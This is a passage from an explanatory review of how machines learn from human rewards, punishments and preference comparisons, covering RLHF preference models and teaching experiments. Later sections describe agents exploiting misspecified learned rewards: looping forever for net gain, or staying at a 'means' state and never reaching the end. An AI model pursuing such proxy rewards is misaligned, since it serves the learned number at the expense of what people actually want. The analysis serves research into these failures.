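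Ho and colleagues also use their theory to explain why other animals rarely teach with rewards and punishments, even though they learn readily from both. They suggest that other animals are less able than humans to infer what a teacher means. Macaque mothers, for example, pucker their lips to encourage their infants to walk, but in a 12-week study, encouraged infants walked significantly more than others in only one week. The researchers' explanation is hard to reconcile with the later suggestion, from the virtual dog experiments, that real dogs understand people's feedback as communication.

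### Punishments that cost nothing

In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) tested whether people think a punishment can work as a message without hurting. In their first experiment, people expected a harmless punishment that communicated a message to be as effective as a harmful one. In the second, people systematically preferred the harmless punishment in some situations. The third showed that people readily look for the message in a punishment, and the fourth showed that they expect someone to learn more from a punishment if its message is easy to infer.

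The first result is the hardest to explain if punishment is only an incentive, because a harmless punishment gives the learner no incentive. The fourth is weaker evidence against this view, because even a reward-maximising learner has to work out which action led to the punishment. The experiments measured what people expect to work. This helps explain how non-experts teach, but it does not show that harmless punishments change behaviour as much as harmful ones.

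People also act on this belief when money is at stake. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes a 2020 study by Molnar and colleagues in which participants could reduce a partner's bonus. They were willing to punish less severely if the partner would read the reason, such as the partner's unfairness in the previous task. They seem to have treated the explanation as a partial substitute for the penalty. But each pair interacted only once, so the punisher had little to gain from improving the partner's behaviour and may have wanted the partner to admit the wrong more than to learn from it.

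A milder punishment can also communicate better. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out that when it is unclear whether someone did wrong, a severe punishment may seem disproportionate and therefore unfair.

The recipient can still misunderstand the message. In *Undoing harm*, Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments that try to undo a harmful action with punishments that try to harm the person who did it. Participants thought people who received the first kind were more likely to change for the better. In scenarios where the recipient was wrong about which kind they had received, participants based their predictions on what the recipient believed, not on the actual punishment.

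### Incentives, habit and suspicion

There is also evidence that rewards and punishments work as incentives. Ho and colleagues cite brain-imaging research finding that people process material rewards and social ones, such as facial expressions, in similar brain regions. They also cite a review of 41 studies concluding that praise and reprimands make children more likely to comply with their parents. Neither finding settles whether feedback works as an incentive or as a message. Praise has to be pleasant even to work as a message, and a child may comply either to get more praise or because the praise has made clear what the parent wants.

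Understanding a punishment may not be enough to change behaviour. *Why don’t some of us learn from punishment?* describes a group of people, called "Compulsives", who knew which actions led to punishment but did not use this knowledge to form a better strategy, even after receiving information meant to improve their decisions.

A learner may also doubt that the punishment was meant to teach. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* reports an experiment in which people could punish other members of their group and retaliate against anyone who punished them. The possibility of retaliation reduced contributions to the group only when members could not communicate. The article suggests that communication let people agree on how to behave, so they saw punishment as enforcing a shared rule rather than as a personal attack.

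*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how an observer interprets a punishment. The model assumes that an authority considers what it stands to gain or lose, the harm to the person punished, and whether the severity fits the offence. The observer sees the authority's choice and uses Bayes' rule to revise beliefs about the act and the authority's motives at the same time.

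A simplified version shows why the two kinds of belief affect each other. Suppose an authority is either fair or spiteful. A fair one punishes 90% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones, while a spiteful one punishes 90% of both. Three observers see the authority punish an act.

| Observer | Probability that the act is wrong: before → after | Probability that the authority is fair: before → after |
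|---|---|---|
| Unsure about the act, trusts the authority | 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.83 |
| Unsure about the act, distrusts the authority | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.12 |
| Thinks the act is harmless, unsure about the authority | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.17 |

The first observer learns a lot about the act. The second learns little, because a spiteful authority would probably have punished the act anyway. The third mainly concludes that the authority is spiteful.

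Radkani and colleagues found similar patterns in people. In their first study, 358 participants read about imaginary societies in which, for example, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". When the authority was just and participants had no other information about the act, they rated it about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if it was punished than if it was not. This difference was about 0.6 points smaller when the authority did not particularly care about justice. The researchers say that punishment failed to communicate wrongness in this case, but by these estimates about half of the effect remained.

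Punishing an act made the authority seem more just to participants who already knew the act was wrong, and less just to those who knew it was harmless. In a second study, with 535 people, participants saw a punishment as stronger evidence that an act was wrong if it came from the offender's ally than if it came from a competitor. In a third, with 361 people, an authority seemed less selfish if it acted against its own interests.

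Repeating a punishment did not always help. In another experiment, participants saw an authority harshly punish four people for daxing. Some participants had learned beforehand that daxing was wrong, and others that it was harmless. By the end, the two groups were still 2.0 points apart on whether daxing was wrong. They were also 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice, although both had started out unsure.

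In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe applies the finding to a toddler who bites a sibling during a squabble and gets a timeout. If biting seemed reasonable to the child, the timeout may seem unfair and fail to teach the lesson. The studies measured the beliefs of adults considering other people's punishments, so they do not show how a punished child would behave.

### Literal and pedagogic people

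A machine that reasons about a person's purpose has to make an assumption about how deliberately that person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption does less harm if it is wrong. They studied robots that infer a person's objective from demonstrations.

A literal person simply pursues the objective, while a pedagogic person acts in a way that makes the objective clear to a learner. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic. Both robots infer the objective from the person's actions, so neither is a reward-maximising learner in the sense of the dog experiments.

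In Milli and Dragan's example, the robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to choose either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both people stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. The literal robot assumes that the person would do this half the time even if the grass were allowed, so it lowers the probability to 1/3. The pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because it assumes that the person would have used the grass if it were allowed. This inference is correct if the person is teaching, but otherwise the robot may become certain that the grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

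We can score each combination by squaring the difference between the robot's probability and the truth (1 if the grass is allowed, 0 if not), then averaging over the possible cases. A lower score is better.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Pedagogic person | 0.06 | 0 |

The pedagogic robot does best with a pedagogic person and worst with a literal one. Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff U:

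U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

H₀ and R₀ are the literal person and robot, and H₁ and R₁ are the pedagogic ones. The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best partner for the pedagogic person, and the third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for the literal person. The second assumes that a pedagogic person teaches a literal robot at least as well as a literal person would. Together, they imply that taking a pedagogic person literally is never worse than treating a literal person as pedagogic.

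A pedagogic robot can still be the better choice. In the grass example, it has the lower average error if more than 60% of people teach deliberately. The literal robot is safer if the designer has no idea what that percentage is, because its worst score is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the pedagogic robot.

### When people try to teach by demonstration

To test the theory, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved through grids that contained a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, which gave eight possible objectives. Some participants earned points only for themselves. The others knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and that they would also receive the learner's points as a bonus. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours, and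 sometimes walked over safe tiles repeatedly to show that they were safe.

As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The theory also predicted that the pedagogic robot would do better than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, but it did slightly worse, although this difference was not significant.

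One reason is that some teachers did not behave as the pedagogic model predicts. That model better described only 70.0% of the people who were teaching, whereas the literal model better described 89.7% of those playing for themselves. When Milli and Dragan simulated a similar mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still the more accurate of the two in that simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

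Milli and Dragan tried a model in which people mix literal and pedagogic actions. It predicted the demonstrations far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic one, but it did not help the robot infer the objective more accurately.

A small example shows how a model that predicts behaviour less accurately can be better for inferring a person's objective. Each of two objectives can lead to behaviour that reveals it or to an ambiguous behaviour that occurs under both. The ambiguous behaviour comes from the second objective twice as often as from the first. One model predicts the revealing behaviours well but treats the ambiguous one as equally likely under both objectives. Another predicts worse overall but gets the two-to-one ratio right. The second model leads to better inferences because the revealing behaviours already identify the objective, so the robot needs a model only to interpret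 the ambiguous one.

### From demonstrations to rewards and punishments

Milli and Dragan's proof does not depend on the type of action, so in principle it also covers a person who presses a reward button. But it is less clear who would count as literal in that case, because a person giving evaluative feedback is nearly always responding to a learner, while someone walking to a goal may have no learner in mind. The closest equivalent is a teacher who marks each action right or wrong without considering what the learner will infer. A pedagogic teacher would choose the responses that best help the learner find the target policy.

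Real teachers may break the assumption behind the second inequality. In the experiment that led to COACH, people praised a virtual dog's detour when it was an improvement. A learner that takes every reward to mean "that was the right action" would learn the detour. It would have done better with a teacher who simply marked the detour wrong. The ranking is then no longer guaranteed, and taking a deliberate teacher literally could be the more harmful mistake.

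The simulations by Loftin and colleagues, on the other hand, support caution. A SABL learner that ignored silence only learned more slowly, while one that misread silence usually didn't learn at all. As in the grass example, drawing too weak a conclusion did less harm than drawing a strong one from a false assumption. But the teachers in these simulations were programs with fixed strategies, and Milli and Dragan's participants gave no rewards or punishments, so neither study shows which assumption would work better with people who teach by giving feedback.

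### Working out what a correction is about

Even when a teacher is clearly trying to help, the learner may not know what the feedback is about. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* discusses an AI assistant that manages a person's calendar and email. The person's feedback may be about an action, a misunderstood goal, a general preference, or the limits of acceptable help. For example, it may be fine for the assistant to reschedule a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting.

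Suppose the user asks for a less crowded Thursday, the assistant moves a call to 8 a.m. on Friday, and the user rejects the change. The new time may clash with something that isn't in the calendar, or the user may dislike early calls. The user may have wanted the assistant to decline new meetings on Thursday and leave existing ones alone. Or the new time may be fine, but the assistant should have asked first.

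The rejection fits all four explanations equally well, but the right response depends on which one is true. An assistant that thinks only the action was wrong will try another time on Friday, which would annoy a user who wanted it to ask first. If the user later agrees to an 8 a.m. call on Monday, a general dislike of early calls becomes unlikely, but the other three explanations remain possible. The assistant could also ask what was wrong, but this would interrupt the user.

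*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* proposes that a language model suggest interpretations of what a person says and does, while a separate record tracks the evidence for each interpretation and its uncertainty. The assistant could then revise an interpretation when the person's priorities change, or ask for clarification when several remain plausible. Developers could also use the record to check the assistant's assumptions about the person. The paper does not test the proposal experimentally. The assistant would also have to detect when none of its interpretations is right. Otherwise, as with SABL's list of possible policies, it could only choose the most likely of several wrong ones.

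## Telling people how the learner learns

SABL and COACH change the algorithm to suit the people who teach it. A designer could instead keep the algorithm and explain to teachers how it learns, or show them what it has learned so far. This has sometimes improved teaching. But in the closest thing to a direct comparison using rewards and punishments, teachers' success depended heavily on which learner they taught and hardly at all on extra information about it.

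### A dog that starts next to the door

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, asked people to train a virtual dog on a row of four tiles with a door at the right end. The dog starts on the tile next to the door and returns there each time it goes through. The teacher succeeds once the dog plans to go right from every tile. A dog that always goes straight through the door never visits the other three tiles, so the teacher first has to drive it away, by punishing steps towards the door or rewarding steps away from it, and then reverse that lesson.

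The researchers looked for the best way to teach by treating teaching itself as a reinforcement-learning problem. The teacher's state is the dog's latest move and all its current action values, and the teacher's action is the reward it gives. The teacher loses one point for each step until the dog has learned the target policy, so the best teaching is the fastest. A deep-learning program, trained on simulated dogs, found a strategy that took 11 steps on average.

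This minimum is the same for every Q-learner, whatever its discount factor or learning rate. On each tile, the dog's choice depends only on which action has the highest value, and a teacher who can see the values and give a reward of any size can always make the latest action's value the highest or lowest. But the human teachers could only give rewards between −1 and 1, which makes a far-sighted dog much harder to correct.

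Suppose a dog has a learning rate of 0.9 and all its values start at zero. It steps left from the tile next to the door and receives 1, which raises the value of that step to 0.9. It steps back to the right and receives another 1. When it steps left again, the teacher gives the strongest punishment, −1. At γ = 0, the value of stepping left falls to −0.81, so one punishment reverses the lesson. At γ = 0.9, the value falls only to 0.51 because the dog also counts the reward it expects for stepping back. It still prefers to go left.

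### Which dogs people could train

The analysis covered 749 people, who each had three dogs to train, with up to 40 steps for each. Everyone saw a "brain scanner", a row of arrows showing how much the dog liked each direction on each tile and what it planned to do. About half could also preview the effect of their feedback before giving it, because the arrows moved as they dragged the feedback slider.

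| Learner | Success with preview | Success without | Steps with preview | Steps without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Action-signalling, adds up feedback | 30% | 33% | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 27% | 26% | 21.8 | 21.2 |

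People did best with the myopic Q-learner, but still failed to train about half of these dogs. When they succeeded, they took about twice as many steps as the best possible teacher. This comparison is slightly unfair to people, because the researchers excluded as luck 203 dogs that people had trained in fewer than 11 steps. Eleven steps is the best possible teacher's average, so that teacher must also have finished sooner on some runs.

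A high learning rate also seems to have helped, although all four Q-learners had the same rate, 0.9. The learner that averages feedback is equivalent to a myopic Q-learner whose learning rate keeps shrinking, so the second response to an action has a weight of one half and the tenth a weight of one tenth. People succeeded in training it about half as often as the myopic Q-learner. It unlearns slowly, and in this task the teacher has to start by teaching it something wrong. Action-signalling learners had done well in the garden task, where teachers never had to reward a wrong move.

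The preview made no detectable difference to how often people succeeded (p = 0.42), though with five of the six learners it shortened successful training by one to four steps. Everyone had the brain scanner, which showed the dog's values, so the experiment does not show whether seeing those values helps. No one learned the rule that changed the values either, so a person with a far-sighted dog could see that a punishment had failed to reverse an arrow but had to guess why.

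Most teachers in the garden had failed to adapt to reward-maximising dogs, but in this task Chuang and colleagues found that people did change their feedback as the dog progressed. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's responses to each move and gave the shuffled feedback to 1,000 simulated dogs, none learned the target policy.

### Training people to answer as the algorithm expects

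Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people express their judgements. Their participants compared pairs of short clips, and an algorithm used the answers to infer a reward. The algorithm must assume what makes people prefer a clip. It can assume that they prefer the one with the higher partial return, which is the reward collected during the clip, or the one with less regret, which is the one that comes closer to the best possible behaviour from the same start.

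The clips showed a van on a grid. It usually lost points for moving and could pick up coins. Its trip ended when it reached a destination, which earned 50 points, or hit a sheep, which lost 50. The algorithm did not have these values, but participants learned them beforehand, so the researchers could work out which answer each assumption predicted.

In one experiment, some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret, with no instruction to use it. In another, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised on 12 pairs with corrections. They then answered a question that named the quantity, such as which path had "the highest score so far". A third experiment changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others said which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

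The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each assumption, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the quantity had a large effect, but a designer can do this only if they already know the reward that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Training avoids that problem. To test whether its effect carried over, the researchers trained people on the van game and then had them judge a spaceship game with different point values. Only the training in partial return carried over. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and were less confident in their calculations, so the researchers suspect fatigue.

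Rewording the question is the easiest method, but it significantly changed the answers only for partial return. Its effects can also be hard to predict. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, a question meant to favour a third assumption significantly shifted answers towards regret. Apart from the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people.

The researchers also fitted rewards to the answers and checked how often these rewards led to near-optimal driving. Showing the quantity and rewording the question both improved the results. Training people in regret also helped, even in the new game, where it had not made their answers fit regret any better. But in the original game, training people in partial return led to worse rewards than no training, even though it made them answer much more as the algorithm assumed.

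The probable reason is that most pairs contained clips of equal length. As with Ji and Chen's comparisons of scores, answers about such pairs cannot show where zero lies on the reward scale, however well people are trained. The learned reward may therefore favour driving around forever over finishing. Learning from partial return improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the destination early.

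### Graphs of confidence and past scores

Showing people a number can also change what they try to achieve. In the Tetris experiment by Li and colleagues, people who saw a graph of the program's uncertainty gave 390% more feedback than people with no graph, while those who saw a graph of its past scores gave 165% more. After training, the program cleared an average of 645 lines per game in the uncertainty group, 1,242 in the score group and 927 in the group with no graph. Each group had only 16 to 19 people and none of these differences was statistically significant, so the evidence that the graphs affected the program's performance is weak.

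The uncertainty graph showed how much the current board differed from boards on which people had already commented. Any feedback on similar boards, right or wrong, lowered it. People in this group commented on a wider range of boards, including ones with blocks piled up in the middle, which may have taught the program little. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, simulated the effect. They concluded that, as in the management saying "you get what you measure", trainers may have been trying to lower the graph even when that made their feedback worse.

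Showing people how confident the learner is can help them decide when to stop teaching. In *AI2T* (2024), users trained a tutoring program by marking the steps it proposed for problems such as adding fractions. Interviews suggested that users who noticed the program's certainty scores successfully used them to judge when it needed no more training.

A more specific kind of help is to tell teachers when the learner has misunderstood them. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of three tokens. Participants also typed what they meant to teach. If someone wanted to teach "large" but showed three small tokens, the robot learned "small". One group was told whether the robot had learned what they intended, and their teaching earned 81% of the maximum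 score. A group told only whether the robot had learned something earned 73%, and a group with no such feedback earned 68%.

The gap between the first two groups was only just significant in a one-sided test. Participants who received feedback on their intentions rated their understanding of the robot no higher than the other groups did, at 2.1 out of 5 compared with 2.2 and 2.3. The feedback seems to have helped them correct mistakes without teaching them how the robot learned. Participants taught the robot by example, so the result may not apply to teaching with rewards.

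Without such help, people have to judge a learner by its behaviour, which can mislead them. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, a robot with scripted movements and glances seemed so responsive that people adjusted their demonstrations to help it, although it was learning nothing. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that when an agent does learn from feedback, it can end up no better, or even worse, than before, so users need a way to compare its old and new behaviour.

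### What instruction costs

People trained to use partial return or regret took about twice as long as those without training, roughly 30 minutes instead of 15 based on the researchers' pay rates. That may be reasonable for paid raters, but not for someone who only wants to correct a household robot. The researchers could also exclude people who had misunderstood the task or were not paying attention, which a company cannot do with its customers. They excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment, mostly for these reasons.

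A short explanation may not displace people's existing ideas about learning. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave nine people a brief introduction to reinforcement learning and then showed them a Q-learner crossing a frozen lake. Participants still described it as memorising tiles and realising things, and one inferred that it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although safety was not part of its reward. The researchers had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged such answers. Even more thorough knowledge does not guarantee a correct reward, since most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a faulty one for at least one layout of the grid.

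None of these studies explained to people how a learner works and then tested them again days later, so the studies do not show how quickly the effects of instruction fade. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* argues that researchers should measure whether people's knowledge lasts after the assistance ends. Richter and colleagues also leave open the question of their feedback's long-term effect.

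Instruction may also make people express something other than what they want. Participants trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for those trained in regret, so many were giving answers they did not fully believe. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their training changes only how people express their goals. But the participants were told how many points everything was worth, so the experiments could not show what happens when people have to work out what they want while answering.

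### Changing the teacher or changing the learner

Fitting the algorithm to people also has drawbacks. In Knox and Stone's maze, none of the robots trained at γ = 0 could find another way to the water when the usual route was blocked. An algorithm based on the assumption that people judge by regret has to estimate the best possible behaviour for each candidate reward, which takes much more computation than adding up points. And a learner that suits people in one task may not suit them in another, as happened with the action-signalling dogs on the row of four tiles.

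The dog experiment by Chuang and colleagues varied both the learner and the information people received. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0 roughly doubled the success rate, while the preview had no detectable effect on it. This favours changing the learner over adding the preview, but the preview was only a small addition to a display that everyone already had.

The comparisons of clips allow a second test. In the training experiment, 54% of untrained people's answers matched partial return. Training people to use partial return raised the match to 76%, while having the algorithm assume regret instead would have raised it to 69%. In the rewording experiment, changing the algorithm's assumption gave a 70% match, compared with 65% for changing the question. In the new game, training did better by this measure, but untrained answers fitted regret better by a measure that also counts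 how confidently a model predicts each answer. A closer match does not always lead to better rewards, since the partial-return training that raised the match to 76% led to worse ones.

Neither study compared giving people a full explanation of a reward-maximising learner with giving them a learner designed for untrained teachers, and there seems to be no experiment that does. A designer could also combine the two, although training people in regret raised the match only from 69% to 75% in the van game, because most of them already answered that way.

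## Preference comparisons: whether people judge outcomes or decisions

Most RLHF systems assume that people prefer the clip with the larger partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that regret better describes how people choose. In the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, untrained people's choices between clips matched regret more often than partial return. If regret is the better description, many reward models have learned something other than a reward, and an agent that adds up their outputs as if they were rewards may go in circles.

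### How RLHF turns choices into a reward

In the usual form of RLHF, a person sees two outputs, such as two chatbot replies or two short clips of a robot, and picks the better one. Metz and colleagues note that people often use "RLHF" to mean learning from such comparisons, although a choice between two outputs is a very limited kind of feedback.

Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives each step of a clip a number. They assume that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

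P(1 over 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the partial returns of the two clips. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then looks for the policy that collects the most of this learned reward.

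RLHF therefore combines the two readings of feedback. It treats each choice as evidence about what the person wants, but assumes this is a quantity that an agent should add up.

### Two clips that start five steps from the goal

The regret model keeps the same formula and replaces the sums. The regret of a clip is

regret = sum over its steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

where V\*(s) is the best return available from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a there and acting as well as possible afterwards. A perfect step has a regret of zero. The person prefers clip 1 with probability

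P(1 over 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁))

If every action has a predictable result, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, and the clip's regret is V\*(start) − [R + V\*(end)]. This is how much worse off the agent is than if it had acted perfectly from the start of the clip.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent starts both clips five steps from the goal. It moves two steps toward the goal in one clip and two steps away from it in the other.

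| | Two steps nearer | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best return available from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best return available from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The two clips have equal partial returns, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that about 98% will choose the clip in which the agent moved nearer.

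Knox and colleagues give a second example, which compares a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall with a clip of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip ends before the car hits anything, so it has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

### What 50 people chose

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues used the van game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later adopted. They taught people the dollar value of everything in the game, then asked them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or were not paying attention, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

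They scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the answers people gave. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the actual answer. The regret model therefore fitted better but still left most of the variation unexplained.

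A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People tended to choose the clip in which the van had improved its position more, which the partial-return model cannot explain.

The choice of model also affected what an agent learned. The researchers used each model to fit rewards to samples of people's choices, then calculated the best policy for each set of rewards. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The comparison favored the partial-return model, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help it. Without those pairs, the partial-return model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

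The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues deliberately designed a game in which bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to spot. However, their participants knew the value of every coin and obstacle, and someone comparing two robots in a kitchen would not have equivalent information.

### Good decisions and good luck

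The van in the study always went where the driver sent it. In a game without chance, a clip has low regret exactly when the rewards already earned and the van's prospects at the end of the clip are good when taken together. The study therefore shows that people consider more than the rewards in the clip, but it doesn't show whether they judge the driver's decisions or the expected outcome.

The partial-return and regret models can make different predictions when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can decline a gamble or take it, with even odds of winning 9 or losing 10. Gambling is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should decline. If it gambles and wins, its partial return is 9, and the partial-return model predicts that nearly everyone will prefer a clip of this agent to a clip of one that declined. Under the regret model, the decision to gamble has a regret of 0.5 even if the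 agent wins, because gambling is worth 0.5 less on average than declining. That model therefore predicts that 62% of people will prefer the agent that declined.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a third model, the change in expected return, which includes both luck and future prospects. It would predict a preference for the winner here, but in a game without chance its predictions match those of regret. Their version of the van game with random tunnels could distinguish the two models, but they used it to test different wordings of the question, so the results are weak evidence of how people judge luck when nobody is trying to influence their answers.

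The gamble also shows why answers based on partial return can be uninformative. If the prize were 11 instead of 9, gambling would be worth 0.5, so the agent should gamble. But a person who always preferred the larger sum would rank winning above declining and declining above losing with either prize, so no number of answers would reveal whether to gamble. Occasional mistakes would help, because people make more of them when two sums are close, so the error rate indicates how far apart they are. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, answers based on regret always identify the best policies.

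Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could ask people to compare both outcomes and decisions. For a lottery, comparing outcomes would show that winning is better than losing, and comparing decisions would show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

### When an algorithm mistakes advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the reward model still fits their answers, because both formulas add up one number per step. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, work out what that number is. It is the negative of the step's regret, which is the action's advantage under the best possible policy. (COACH uses the advantage under the learner's current policy.)

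On the three-cell row, suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and people compare clips by regret. A step forward has an advantage of 0. A step back has an advantage of −2, because the learner spends one step going back and another returning. If a program uses these advantages as rewards, every trip back and forth adds −2 to the total, so the learner does best by walking straight through the door.

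Knox and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so the sum of an agent's advantages can never exceed zero, and it equals zero only if the agent acts perfectly throughout. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best future reward is always zero. Mistaking the advantage for a reward amounts to adding the shaping bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell to the true reward, with V\* as the potential. In simulations, Q-learning learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

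The harm comes from errors in the learned numbers. Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine which reward counts as zero, so the reward model may add the same constant to every step. Adding 1.5 would change the value of a step forward from 0 to 1.5 and the value of a step back from −2 to −0.5. A trip back and forth would then earn a total reward of 1. Without discounting, a reward-maximising learner would repeat that trip forever, although the people who compared the clips never preferred a step back. If the constant were 0.5, the trip's total reward would be −1 and the learner would still use the door.

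An agent that takes the action with the highest number in each state avoids the problem, because the constant doesn't change which number is higher (here, 1.5 rather than −0.5). TAMER uses this rule, with γ = 0. Knox and colleagues consider it the better way to use the learned function if people's choices reflect regret, because it also requires no planning ahead.

They compared this rule with reward maximisation in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. The two performed differently in only 75 of them. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from the most rewarding loop on the grid and whether the agent was supposed to finish the task. A loop with a net gain kept the agent from ever finishing. If every loop brought a net loss, the agent ended the task as soon as it could, even when it should have carried on.

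A partial remedy is to let some clips run past the end of the task and fix the reward at zero for every later step. Clips of equal length can then contain different numbers of real steps, so the constant no longer cancels. In the simulations, this moved the best value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way to it. The artificial comparisons that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added, in which one van reached its destination early, probably helped for the same reason.

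### Single replies and whole conversations

Developers who fine-tune a chatbot usually ask people to compare two complete replies to the same prompt. The reward model gives each reply a single score, and training favors high-scoring replies without counting anything that happens later in the conversation, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Because there is no second step, the chatbot has no loop to exploit, and adding a constant to every score does not change which reply is best.

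The chatbot writes its reply as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), but in the standard method, it receives the learned reward only with the last token. A constant added to the score therefore counts once per reply, however long the reply is.

Knox and colleagues argue that the regret model explains this practice better than the partial-return model does. A conversation has many turns, and nothing in the partial-return model justifies ignoring the later ones. If the scores are advantages, they already reflect what each reply makes possible later, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead.

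By the same argument, this protection would end if developers trained a chatbot to maximise its total score over a conversation. If a typical helpful reply scored 2, a chatbot that answered in one turn would earn 2, while one that spread the answer over five turns could earn 10. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, developers have not yet widely used comparisons that span several turns.

### Mistaking the means for the end

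*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) is less reassuring about people who take the future into account. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them but an assistant concludes that she likes them, it will cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

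Their formal example has three states. An agent waits in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, passes through a means state with a reward of −1, reaches an end state with a large reward, and returns to the ordinary state. If the end state's reward is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

If people like to see the agent at the means because they know what comes next, the reward model may give that state 5 instead of −1. Going round then earns a learned reward of 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and never reaches the end. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind causes this failure if the end is valuable enough and the wait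 long enough.

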